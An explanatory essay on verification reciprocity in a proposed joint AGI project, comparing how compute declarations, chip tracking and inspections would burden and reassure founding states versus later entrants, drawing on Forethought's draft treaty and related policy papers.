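# Should the founders of a joint AGI project accept the checks they demand of new members?

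## Joint AGI projects, their founders and their applicants

In a joint AGI project, several governments together sponsor and oversee the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). No such project exists yet. The most detailed proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), uses a demanding definition of AGI: a system, or collection of systems, that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks humans can do, at any level of expertise and more cheaply than humans.

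The founders of a joint AGI project are the states that set it up and write its first rules. Entrants are the states that apply afterwards, whether or not they have joined yet. The founders would have to decide what entrants must show about the computing power they hold and how they use it, and whether to show the same things themselves.

One reason for states to build AGI together is cost. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of the leading training run at about $0.5 billion in 2025 and projects $6.6 billion for 2028, while the leading cluster of chips goes from $3 billion to more than $20 billion. The method behind these figures has serious limitations, according to the paper. Forethought cares more about gaining time. A project with even a short monopoly on AGI can slow down at dangerous moments, and Forethought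 thinks that being able to pause for just a few months could be very valuable.

A pause in training is only worthwhile if nobody else is training in the meantime. A member that gives the project its money and engineers, and gives up its own large training runs, loses badly if another member keeps a second programme going at home. Members therefore have reason to want proof that the others have stopped too. Computing power is the natural thing to check, because AI chips have to be manufactured, shipped, housed and powered, which makes them much easier for outsiders to count than ideas or algorithms.

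By a rough calculation, the United States, the state most likely to lead a joint AGI project, could also most easily cheat by running another on the side. Forethought would limit training runs outside the project to 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 of these per second at its peak, and a long run might achieve 40% of that, so a run at the limit takes about 2.5 × 10^12 chip-seconds. Using October 2025 data from the research institute Epoch AI, Abecassis and colleagues give the United States the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s, China 231,000 and the other G7 countries 79,000 between them. Using all of these chips, the United States would finish in about 27 days, China in about four months and the rest of the G7 in about a year. No state would devote all its chips to one run, and stocks have grown since,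 so the absolute times mean little, and the ratios between them are a better guide to who could most easily cheat.

### Declarations, tracking and inspections

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps its commitments. Three instruments could supply that evidence for computing power.

A compute declaration is a state's formal statement of its AI chips, data centres and large training runs. The rules would probably include a FLOP threshold, an amount of computation above which a state must declare a run or seek approval for it. A declaration gives everyone else a baseline, but on its own it is an unverified claim.

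Chip tracking follows AI chips from factory to data centre using serial numbers, records or location signals. Other states can use it to check a state's declaration against evidence that the state did not produce itself. Tracking can show that 50,000 chips went to a particular site, but it reveals much less about what they were used for there.

An inspection is a visit or continuous on-site monitoring by people or instruments under the authority of someone other than the inspected state. A joint project could employ its own inspectors in a technical secretariat that answers to all the members jointly. Of the possible checks, inspections can give the closest view of how a state uses its chips, but they are also the most likely to reveal things the state has good reason to hide.

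### "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published its proposal in January 2026. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought's overview of the papers around the proposal, describes most of them as closer to work in progress, from a line of research that the organisation does not plan to pursue further. The proposal's author expects to be wrong about many specifics. Most proposals on this scale stay very general, but this one comes with a plain-English draft treaty, so readers can check what each party would owe the others.

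Forethought suggests modelling a joint AGI project on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States would run the project from day to day, and other countries would have real influence over a small number of decisions.

Five of the nine founders are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are included because the semiconductor supply chain depends on them. Taiwan matters to that chain at least as much, but Forethought leaves it out to improve the chances that China will join. China is not a founder either, because Forethought presumes the United States would refuse. Forethought concedes that the group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population,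 but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get some international control over AGI.

The order of events matters for everyone else. In Forethought's scenario a small group of democracies first forms a coalition, then strikes an agreement with the United States, and only then do the founders invite others. Entrants therefore meet rules that the founders have already settled. The draft treaty opens membership to all other economic areas, with China, the European Union and "Chinese Taipei" as examples, and to companies worth more than $1 trillion. (Germany and the Netherlands would thus be founders in their own right and also part of an entrant, the EU. The draft leaves open which status would govern a data centre in Frankfurt.)

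A country can also stay outside the project and remain "in good standing" if it has not trained models above the limit without permission and has not attacked members, through cyberattacks or otherwise. Such countries get a fraction of the profits, paid access to the models the project makes available, trade in AI products and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that lose good standing lose all AI-related trade.

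| Group | Equity | Votes | Right to buy frontier chips | Kill switches and shares of encrypted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eight other founders | 15% between them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Later members | Up to 23%, sold in stages | Countries only | Countries only | No |
| Non-members in good standing | 10% | Unclear | Not among their benefits | No |

Members vote in proportion to their equity. Most decisions need only a simple majority, which the United States holds by itself. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and, in the body of the proposal, the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine), but the draft treaty omits this second condition. Forethought justifies the American majority on grounds of feasibility. It argues that the United States already dominates AI, and that the most likely alternative to an international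 project is one in which it dominates without partners.

### Who is checked under the draft treaty

The main duty in the draft applies to every member country, including the founders. To train a model above 10^27 FLOP, a member needs the project's approval and must accept oversight to verify that the model is not acquiring the ability to "meaningfully automate AI R&D". Forethought singles out that ability because it would like to restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, though it is unsure whether this is technically feasible. Similarly, countries outside the project are in good standing only if they have "verifiably" not tried to train above the limit without permission.

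So the draft's wording does not exempt the founders, but the draft provides no means of carrying out the checks. It contains no compute declarations, chip tracking, right of inspection or technical secretariat, and it makes nobody in particular responsible for oversight. A two-thirds vote settles whether a non-member is in good standing, but the voters have no standard or procedure for judging whether a country has "verifiably" complied. The project learns of a run when a member applies for approval, but it has no way to find one that a member or non-member conceals. These omissions say little about intent, because the text is a short sketch and its author may have left inspection for later. Under the draft's voting rules, however, the United States would have most of the say in how to fill the gap, and therefore in whether founders and entrants face the same checks in practice.

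Enforcement of the project's agreements is on the draft's list of major decisions, which need two thirds of the vote. If the United States votes against, everyone else can reach at most 48%, so it can block any enforcement action against itself. No other state could do this alone, since the other eight founders hold 15% between them and a single entrant that bought all 23% of the equity on sale would still fall short of the third needed to block a decision.

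Ordinary decisions may matter even more. The list of major decisions omits both approval of a member's training run above the limit and changes to the limit itself, which the draft leaves to the project because capabilities and algorithms will change. Read literally, the draft puts both to a simple majority. The United States could then approve its own run outside the project and turn down another member's. Moving the limit arguably amounts to amending the treaty, which does need two thirds, and Forethought may well not have intended any of this. But a limit that binds all members equally means less if the United States can approve its own runs above it.

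The United States holds 52% of the equity, but its share of the votes can be higher because companies can buy equity without getting a vote. Once voting equity falls below 78% of the total, the American share of the votes passes two thirds. If only the founders' equity counted at the start, the United States would have 52 votes out of 67, or about 78%, and under the draft treaty it could take major decisions by itself. The requirement for six founders to agree would prevent that, but it is missing from the treaty text.

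Forethought worries that one founder, the United States, could take full control of the data centres once AGI exists. To guard against this, half of the project's computing power would sit in the United States and half in other founders' territory, and the leadership of every founder would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and divide them among the founders, so that decrypting them would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Both safeguards appear in the body of the proposal but not in the draft treaty.

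These are serious constraints on the leading founder, arguably stronger than an inspection, because the other founders could act on them without first proving anything to a board. But they cover only what the project owns, so a kill switch in a project data centre would not affect a separate cluster that a founder never mentioned. Entrants also hold neither the switches nor the weights. If China or India joined and came to suspect the United States, the new member would have to persuade some of America's closest allies to act.

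### A project without the United States or China

The blueprint by Abecassis and 28 co-authors, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is hosted on the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's website. It addresses a different group of states, "bridge powers", which have significant AI talent, data and computing infrastructure but are too small to sustain frontier development alone. The aim is for them to reach or approach the frontier together and so avoid depending on American or Chinese systems.

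The blueprint sets much looser membership terms than Forethought's draft. Participants could range from founding members to research partners, which is meant to widen cooperation while letting core members keep their strategic autonomy and take account of national security risks. The founding members would decide whether to license the resulting models, run them centrally for members or release them openly. Member states would oversee an appointed leadership with operational autonomy, because Abecassis and colleagues want to avoid the slow consensus-building that has hampered some earlier multinational projects. The blueprint sets no checks on any member's own computing power, including the founders'.

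The main reason is probably that its members promise much less. The blueprint doesn't stop members from training their own models, so a separate national programme would not be a violation for inspectors to detect. Abecassis and colleagues even point to federated learning, in which several computing centres contribute to one training process, as a way for states to pool capacity while each keeps full control of its data and infrastructure. Verification is needed mostly to enforce a ban on training outside the project, so a project that drops the ban can also drop most of the inspections. In Forethought's view, it would also lose much of its purpose, because its members could no longer count on having time to pause.

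Some accounting would still be needed. The blueprint suggests that members could contribute money, computing power, data or talent and receive licensing rights and access in proportion. A state would then have a reason to overstate the chips it contributes, whereas a limit like Forethought's gives it a reason to understate how many it has. The partnership would also try to minimise its use of foreign-owned computing power, so it would need to know who owns the chips.

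### What governments have set up so far

Neither proposal has led to negotiations. The closest thing so far is a set of talks between the United States and China, which concern AI risks rather than building AGI together. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same but uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Neither government has announced inspections, and an incident channel would not need them because each side would report on itself.

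Even self-reporting would take preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

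The two governments had promised another exchange by November, but Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November before it took place. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that this understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained publicly how anyone would monitor compliance. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details.

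At the same appearance Trump said that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. Forethought's plan requires half of the project's computing power to be outside the United States, so American policy is moving away from the plan on this point. One side also still imposes chip controls on the other. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

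The dialogue was due to take place on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent had said beforehand he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That exchange would cover the models but not each country's stock of chips. The outcome of the session, if it went ahead as planned, is still unknown.

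## What reciprocity in verification can mean

The incident channel between the United States and China treats both countries alike because each reports on itself, but each receives only the evidence the other chooses to share. Two states can therefore have equal obligations and still verify nothing. A joint AGI project that promised "the same checks for all" could leave its new members in much the same position.

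### Six questions behind one phrase

"The same checks for all" covers six separate questions. A project can treat founders and new members equally on some and very unequally on others, even if every member signs the same text.

| Question | One way founders could keep an advantage |
|---|---|
| Who owes the duty? | Only states that join later must declare their chips |
| Whom do inspectors check? | Every member makes a declaration, but inspectors visit only entrants |
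| How closely do they look? | Entrants host permanent monitoring equipment, while founders file an annual report |
| Who employs the inspectors? | One founder's government pays and directs them |
| Who reads the findings? | Founders get the full reports and entrants get a summary |
| What follows a breach? | Entrants lose access to chips, while a founder can block action against itself |

Duties and checks can exist without each other. Nuclear-armed states have let inspectors into some civilian facilities through voluntary offers, without a general duty to accept inspection. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the founders have a duty, but nobody is assigned to check whether they keep it.

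Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty with a similar mixture, though its aim is to halt progress towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) rather than to set up a joint project. Every party would face the same limits, with training runs banned above 10^24 FLOP and monitored above 10^22. A technical body would coordinate verification, but the United States and China would initially be the only members of the governing council, and the agreement would give particular support to their independent efforts to verify compliance. Scher and colleagues defend this as reflecting who holds power over AI, and they expect that other influential states may join the council. Until then, a smaller state would have the same duties as the two leaders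 but much less ability to check whether they were complying.

The political scientist Caroline Fehl (2013), in *Unequal power and the institutional design of global governance*, distinguishes three kinds of inequality in arms control institutions. Hierarchy is any recognised difference in rights among a group's members. Exclusivity means that a club of states decides matters without the rest. Informality means that states work through loose understandings instead of binding rules. Fehl treats informality separately because it has its own effects even where hierarchy or exclusivity is also present.

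A joint AGI project could easily have all three. Giving entrants fewer rights than founders would create a hierarchy, and requiring states outside the project to respect its training limit would make it an exclusive institution. Fehl notes that exclusive institutions need more enforcement power than hierarchies do, such as control of technological resources. The founders in Forethought's proposal would have much of that power through the chip supply chain. Informality is harder to spot because it doesn't appear in the treaty. If the Five Eyes members told one another about their data centres through existing intelligence channels, they would know more than the other members.

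In her history of arms control since 1945, Fehl found no recent trend towards deeper inequality, but she found that states repeatedly replaced one form of inequality with another or added a new form to it. This is a reason not to fix only the most visible inequality. Founders who gave up an exemption from inspection might, for example, keep control of who reads the reports.

### Four forms of reciprocity

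A founder might have 100 data centres and an entrant ten. The project would want to check whether either was secretly conducting a large training run.

Under identical procedures, the same rules apply to founders and new members. For example, every member might receive ten inspections a year. Anyone can test for this form of reciprocity by swapping the names of the states in the rules and checking that nothing changes.

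Equal assurance means that each side ends up equally sure that the other is complying. This can require unequal numbers of inspections. Suppose the entrant has 10 data centres, the founder has 100, and one in each country hides a run. Inspectors visit ten different sites in each country, chosen at random, and always recognise a hidden run when they visit the right site. They are certain to catch the entrant but have only a 10% chance of catching the founder. Equal assurance would require visiting all 100 of the founder's sites.

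Speed matters as well. By the rough calculation in the previous section, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take all of America's chips about 27 days and all of China's about four months. If inspectors came every three months and could see only what was running that day, the United States could start and finish between visits. China could not. The same timetable would therefore tell Washington much more about Beijing than it told Beijing about Washington. (States also learn about one another from satellites, company reports and journalists, so equal assurance may need fewer visits to a country where more information is public.)

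Equal burden means that each side gives up as much as the other to be verified, counting money, time and secrets. If the founder has ten times as many sites as the entrant, a hundred visits to the founder and ten to the entrant would be an unequal burden in total but an equal one per site. Negotiators would have to choose a measure, and no measure is neutral. An afternoon's visit to a cluster that also does weapons research exposes more than an afternoon's visit to a university cluster. The INF Treaty, which abolished a class of American and Soviet missiles, applied the same rules to both countries but burdened the Soviet Union more because it had more missiles to destroy.

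If two states had similar numbers of chips and similar secrets, identical procedures would probably give them roughly equal assurance and impose roughly equal burdens. The members of a joint AGI project would differ so much in size that identical procedures would not have these effects.

A bargain can be reciprocal even when the verification is one-sided, because the two sides can exchange different things. The entrant might open its ten data centres to inspection in return for access to the project's models, while the founder opens nothing. That access can compensate the entrant for the burden of inspection, but it cannot give the entrant any assurance, because it does not show what the founder is training elsewhere.

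Such exchanges are common in international politics. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* describes how powerful states write legal safeguards into an organisation's founding contract to win the support of weaker ones. The think tank BASIC argues that the legitimacy of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) depends on the expectation that if one group of states makes concessions, the others will make measurable progress in return.

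States may also accept unequal terms in return for status. Fehl (2015) points out in *Understanding the Puzzle of Unequal Recognition* that the NPT denies most states the right to nuclear weapons but responded to their demands for equal participation and for recognition of their national identities and achievements. This suggests that entrants to a joint AGI project might value a real say in writing the inspection rules, regardless of what the inspections revealed. Founders who had already settled the rules would have less of a say to offer.

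### Specific and diffuse reciprocity

Robert Keohane's *Reciprocity in international relations* (*International Organization*, 1986) distinguishes specific from diffuse reciprocity, a distinction that applies across these four forms. Its abstract defines specific reciprocity as an exchange of items of equivalent value between specified partners. In diffuse reciprocity, the standard of equivalence is looser, a state may regard its partners as a group, and norms of obligation matter. Keohane took the idea from the sociologist Peter Blau, who contrasted economic exchange, in which the parties specify the benefits precisely and need no trust, with social exchange, which involves vaguer obligations over time.

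A rule that a founder must accept one inspection for each inspection of an entrant would be specific reciprocity. If members opened their sites without counting visits, because everyone was helping to keep the project going, the reciprocity would be diffuse. Exchanges of unlike things can also be specific or diffuse. Forethought's draft gives members a fairly definite benefit, the right to buy frontier chips. It promises countries outside the project but in good standing "a fair share of newly-valuable resources", without defining the share or the resources.

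Keohane thought that neither specific nor diffuse reciprocity was a perfect formula for cooperation. Specific reciprocity suits states that distrust each other, since each can stop cooperating when the other does. In verification, that is also its weakness. If a founder refuses a visit and the entrant refuses one in return, both lose evidence when they have most reason to want it. Diffuse reciprocity can survive a missed visit, but Keohane notes that it makes cooperation depend on the group continuing to function successfully.

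A joint AGI project might not last long in its original form. Forethought describes its draft as interim. Definitive arrangements would replace it within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. The founders may also need the entrants much less once AGI exists.

Game theorists study this sort of problem with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. If they know how many rounds they will play, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last one. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and so on back to the first round. Keohane adds that even a little uncertainty can make reciprocity rational again when the players have different information. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so cooperation in the project need not break down in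 this way. Still, an entrant would be wise to discount vague benefits that founders promise to deliver after AGI.

The order of exchange matters too. Deborah Welch Larson (1998), in *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations*, observes that whoever moves first in a sequential exchange risks exploitation and so has to trust the other party. An entrant that opened its data centres before receiving access to models would take this risk, because it could not take back what inspectors had learned, while the founders could withdraw access at any time.

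### Hard cases

Suppose every member has to declare training runs above 10^27 FLOP, but only entrants are planning any, because the founders do all their large training inside the project. The procedures are identical, and an entrant has a weak case if it complains only that it has more to declare, since it is the one planning the restricted runs. It has a much better case if inspectors attend only declared runs, because then they would never visit a founder. To assure entrants that the founders are complying, inspectors would also have to look for undeclared runs in the founders' territory.

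The threshold may be unfair as well. If a founder's better algorithms let it reach a dangerous capability with 4 × 10^26 FLOP while an entrant needed three times as much, only the entrant would cross the threshold. The founders' choice of threshold also determines whose plans it affects. By the estimates that Scher and colleagues cite, training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Their proposal would prohibit new runs of either size, whereas Forethought's limit is at least 200 times higher than either run.

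If one founder employs all the inspectors and sends them everywhere, including to its own data centres, everyone faces the same procedure, but that founder is in effect inspecting itself. The other founders have as much reason to complain as the entrants, because none of them gets independent evidence about that founder. It also learns a great deal about everyone else's facilities. Its inspectors may be honest, but it cannot prove this, so even a founder that follows the rules would gain from handing inspections to a technical secretariat.

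An exemption that lets every member keep inspectors out of its military data centres also gives members very unequal assurance when only founders have such sites. Suppose one founder has 100,000 H100 chips in exempt sites. With the earlier assumptions about speed, it could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 290 days without any inspection. Entrants can fairly complain, and so can any founder without military clusters. The founder may have good reasons for secrecy, but those reasons are not evidence of how it uses the chips. Entrants could match the founders by building exempt clusters of their own, but then everyone would know less. It would be better to establish that the exempt sites hold too few chips to matter.

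An entrant with almost no chips raises the opposite problem. A country with 500 H100s would need about 160 years to complete the same run. The founders can be almost sure it is complying if chip tracking shows that it has no large hidden stock and it declares any capacity it rents abroad. To be equally sure that the founders are complying, the entrant would need much closer checks on them than they need on it.

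A founder might object that mutual checks would expose its valuable secrets to a state that has none. This is a reasonable complaint about burden, which the project could address by limiting the technical detail in members' reports, but it would not justify leaving the founder unchecked. The entrant might offer the founder something else in return, perhaps support in votes. Keohane describes similar exchanges between patrons and clients, in which the client's political deference can balance an otherwise unequal exchange. But a state that trades its votes in this way may find it hard to accuse the founder of cheating.

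Lighter checks would also have to end if the entrant bought many more chips. Keohane notes a similar problem in trade rules, where developing countries had exceptions from full reciprocity and governments argued about when newly industrialising ones should "graduate". Tiers meant to be permanent might not last either. *Stratification gone awry*, an article on unequal membership in intergovernmental organisations, finds that such tiers can be highly unstable because of pressure from below.

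Finally, the founders might inspect one another thoroughly and show the entrants nothing. This is full reciprocity among the founders, but it gives entrants at most indirect reassurance. A founder that caught another cheating might raise the alarm, particularly if their interests conflicted. It might equally prefer to settle the matter privately, especially if the two were close allies. Entrants can fairly complain that they have to take the founders' word for one another. This would be easier to fix than the other cases, because the inspections are already happening and the founders would only need to share credible findings.

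### A classification by what entrants can learn

In all five cases, the strength of the entrant's complaint depends mostly on whether the entrant can get reliable evidence about the founders. The number of inspections each side receives and the wording of the rules are poor guides to whether it can. The classification below therefore uses equal assurance as its main test.

| Class | What entrants can establish about founders | Example |
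|---|---|---|
| Full reciprocity | About as much as founders can establish about them | Close checks on founders and light ones on an entrant with few chips, with findings shared |
| Partial reciprocity | Something reliable, but with gaps that founders do not face | Independent inspections that leave out some military clusters |
| Nominal reciprocity | Nothing they can rely on, although founders undergo checks or are formally subject to them | A founder that inspects itself, or founders who keep their findings from entrants |
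| One-sided verification | Nothing from the checks, which cover only entrants | Access to models in return for inspection |

The burden of verification and the compensation for accepting it should be described separately, because either can vary within any class. Full reciprocity may burden a founder far more than an entrant, and founders could offer generous or miserly terms for one-sided verification. More generous terms would make the bargain better for the entrant without changing its class.

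## What declarations, chip tracking and inspections would ask of each side

How much an entrant can learn about a founder depends on what each check can show. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must establish that a state's declared computing complies with the rules and that the state does no undeclared computing, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. Declarations and inspections help mainly with the first task. Undeclared computing is harder to rule out, especially in a country with millions of chips.

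### Compute declarations

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a form of declaration that would need no new technology. Each state would report where its AI data centres are, count the chips in them and update a registry whenever chips move or change owner. Inspectors would then visit and look for a random sample of the registered chips. Scher and Thiergart think the registry would take less than a year to set up.

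The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already runs a similar system for nuclear material. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 of the agency's tools. One of these, the physical inventory listing, requires a nuclear facility to itemise its material by type, quantity, form and location, with any changes since the last report. The AI version would list a data centre's chips, processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment, and would go confidentially to a central authority. Krawec rates its feasibility as low because no authority has the power to demand it. The members of a joint AGI project could give their technical secretariat that power, so this obstacle looks smaller for them.

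A list of hardware doesn't show what the hardware is doing, so operators would also have to log the work their chips do. In "compute accounting", inspectors add up the chip time used by the logged work and check that the remaining chip time is too little for a prohibited training run.

A new member with two or three data centres would submit a short declaration that revealed most of its AI capacity. A founder's declaration would be far longer and would mostly cover property its government doesn't own. In the United States, for example, companies own most of the AI chips, so the government would first have to make them report. If a company under-reported, the national declaration could be false even though no official had lied.

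The other side can't conclude much from a declaration without other information to compare it with. Krawec credits the IAEA's success partly to constant cross-checking between what states report, what inspectors find and what the agency learns elsewhere, such as from news reports and scientific papers. A good deal of outside information about AI chips already exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the facilities for only 15% of the total. An entrant could use ownership data like this to judge whether a founder's declared total was roughly right, but not to find a site missing from the declaration. Entrants could start gathering outside information without permission. Krawec rates the feasibility of a public database of open-source information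 about AI as high, and independent researchers could build it.

A state can get around a declaration requirement by leaving things out. This is risky, because inspectors who later find an unlisted cluster can establish a violation without proving what the cluster was for.

### Chip tracking

Chip tracking checks a declaration against records from the chip industry. This is practical because a handful of companies dominate production. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Trackers would record each chip at the factory, follow it through testing, packaging and shipping, and enter it in a registry when it reached a data centre.

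In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe how the United States could track chips it sells abroad. In one method, an auditor picks a random sample of chips and compares the export licence, invoice, shipping documents and warehouse receipts for each. Avellar and Grunewald rate paperwork alone as ineffective, since sellers can forge documents and hide behind obscure corporate structures. They rate random returns higher. In these, the owner has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send a particular chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If the right chip arrives in time, it was almost certainly in that country when the request came.

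Chips can also help to show where they are. A server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which replies using a secret key that identifies it. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply means that the chip is nearby. A slow reply proves little, because an operator can send traffic by a longer route. Avellar and Grunewald mention that a quick reply can be faked by using unusually fast private fibre links, which can make a chip seem closer than it is, or by tampering with the servers that measure the delay. If someone extracts a chip's secret key, they can also use it to make other hardware pass as that chip.

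Nvidia is developing its own version, which uses servers that it runs. That may suit an American regulator monitoring foreign buyers, but a Chinese official would have little reason to trust an American company's servers to locate chips in Texas. A reciprocal system would need servers that both sides had vetted. Random returns would need a similar change. Perhaps a Chinese or Indian consulate could call in chips from American data centres, or the technical secretariat could do it.

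Existing American plans for chip tracking would cover only chips abroad. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, is meant to stop smuggling to China. The committee text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) applies to chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one, so it would not cover a chip that an American company buys and installs at home. A House committee passed the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), but in a form that does not require location-tracking technology. Congress was still considering the bill in mid-November. The semiconductor industry's trade association had called the bill's tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could implement them, according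 to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

The United States would therefore start with a large advantage. Its export authorities already hold licence applications and shipping records for many of the chips entrants bought, but entrants have no comparable records of American purchases. For an entrant that buys its chips from American companies, tracking would mostly confirm what Washington could already estimate. An entrant that makes its own chips, as China does, would have to disclose much more, because trackers would need access to its factories.

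Entrants would not get anywhere near equal assurance unless a founder opened its domestic sales records. TSMC could give entrants some help. If they knew how many chips had been made worldwide and how many were in other countries, they could work out the most that the founders could hold. Since Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, some of the best evidence about American chips might come from a company in an entrant's territory.

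Even perfect tracking of new chips would miss those that companies sold before it began, and inspectors would still have to find out what the tracked ones were doing.

### Inspections

Avellar and Grunewald suggest an inspection procedure in which the operator first sends inspectors its inventory, a plan of the racks, its shipping logs and the names of the staff who will escort them. On site, the inspectors choose serial numbers at random, find those chips, check that they work and photograph them.

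A case that American prosecutors brought in 2026 against three men linked to the server maker Super Micro illustrates why it matters to check that the chips work. The indictment alleges a scheme that used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment already smuggled to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A government could try the same thing with a much larger budget and its own guards at the gate.

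The Chip Security Act lists "periodic" audits as one way for exporters to comply, and Rehman objects that operators could move incriminating equipment before a predictable visit. Short notice would help, but inspectors might still need cameras to cover the weeks between visits.

Counting chips does not reveal what they are computing. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would therefore require parties to accept continuous on-site verification of chip use at their declared facilities. The methods include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and mechanisms in the chips themselves. If these cannot provide enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would verify that they stay off.

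The article applies to the United States and China as well as everyone else. It also requires inspectors to treat facilities differently depending on how likely they are to be used for AI and how sensitive they are for national security. There are good reasons for this, but in a joint AGI project it could create an unstated exemption for founders' military data centres.

In one method from the draft, the operator provides enough information for a trusted data centre to repeat part of a declared training run and report only whether the results match. If they do, inspectors can conclude that the chips were used as the operator claimed. But the operator has to share its code with the data centre, and Scher and Thiergart think that code might be among the most sensitive information a government has. An entrant whose largest model is some way behind the frontier would give up less.

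Another option is to limit how the chips communicate. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and only a slow one to the outside. To train a large model across many groups, the chips would have to exchange gradients (the calculations used to update the model) far faster than the slow connection allows. Answering users' questions in text requires sending much less data, so that could continue. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising options if states need verification soon. They warn that it might interfere with permitted image or video services, and that changes in training methods could weaken it.

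Less intrusive measurements are easier to fool. An operator might run a training job 20% slower so that its power use looked like that of a model answering questions, and a state could easily accept the delay. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic on the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. That would provide raw evidence of how the chips were used, but the proposal does not address undeclared computing.

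An entrant with three sites could host inspectors at all of them. A founder with hundreds would have to either host far more inspectors or move its chips into fewer buildings. Scher and colleagues would have states do the latter. Their draft starts monitoring at the equivalent of just 16 H100s, as Koopmanschap and Barten read it, so it would also affect a founder's universities and smaller companies.

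### The same checks on unequal stocks

Suppose a founder declares 10 million chips and an entrant declares 50,000. Each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, and both declarations are wrong by 1%.

| Illustrative case | Founder | Entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Declared chips | 10,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Chips missing if 1% are not there | 100,000 | 500 |
| Time the missing chips need for 10^27 FLOP | About 290 days | About 158 years |
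| Random checks for a 95% chance of finding a 1% shortfall | About 300 | About 300 |
| Random checks for a 95% chance of finding 500 missing chips | About 60,000 | About 300 |

The numbers of checks come from a standard formula, P = 1 − (1 − f)^n, where f is the fraction of declared chips that are missing, n is the number of chips that inspectors choose at random, and P is the probability that at least one of those chips is missing. If 1% are missing, inspectors have a 99% chance of finding any one chip in place. The chance that they find all 300 chips they check in place is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of discovering the shortfall.

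The formula leaves out the size of the stock, an approximation that holds as long as inspectors check only a small part of it. So 300 checks give the same confidence about a 1% shortfall in either country, but only the founder's 1% is large enough to matter at Forethought's limit. Finding 500 missing chips in the founder's stock would mean detecting a shortfall of one chip in 20,000, which is why it would take 60,000 checks.

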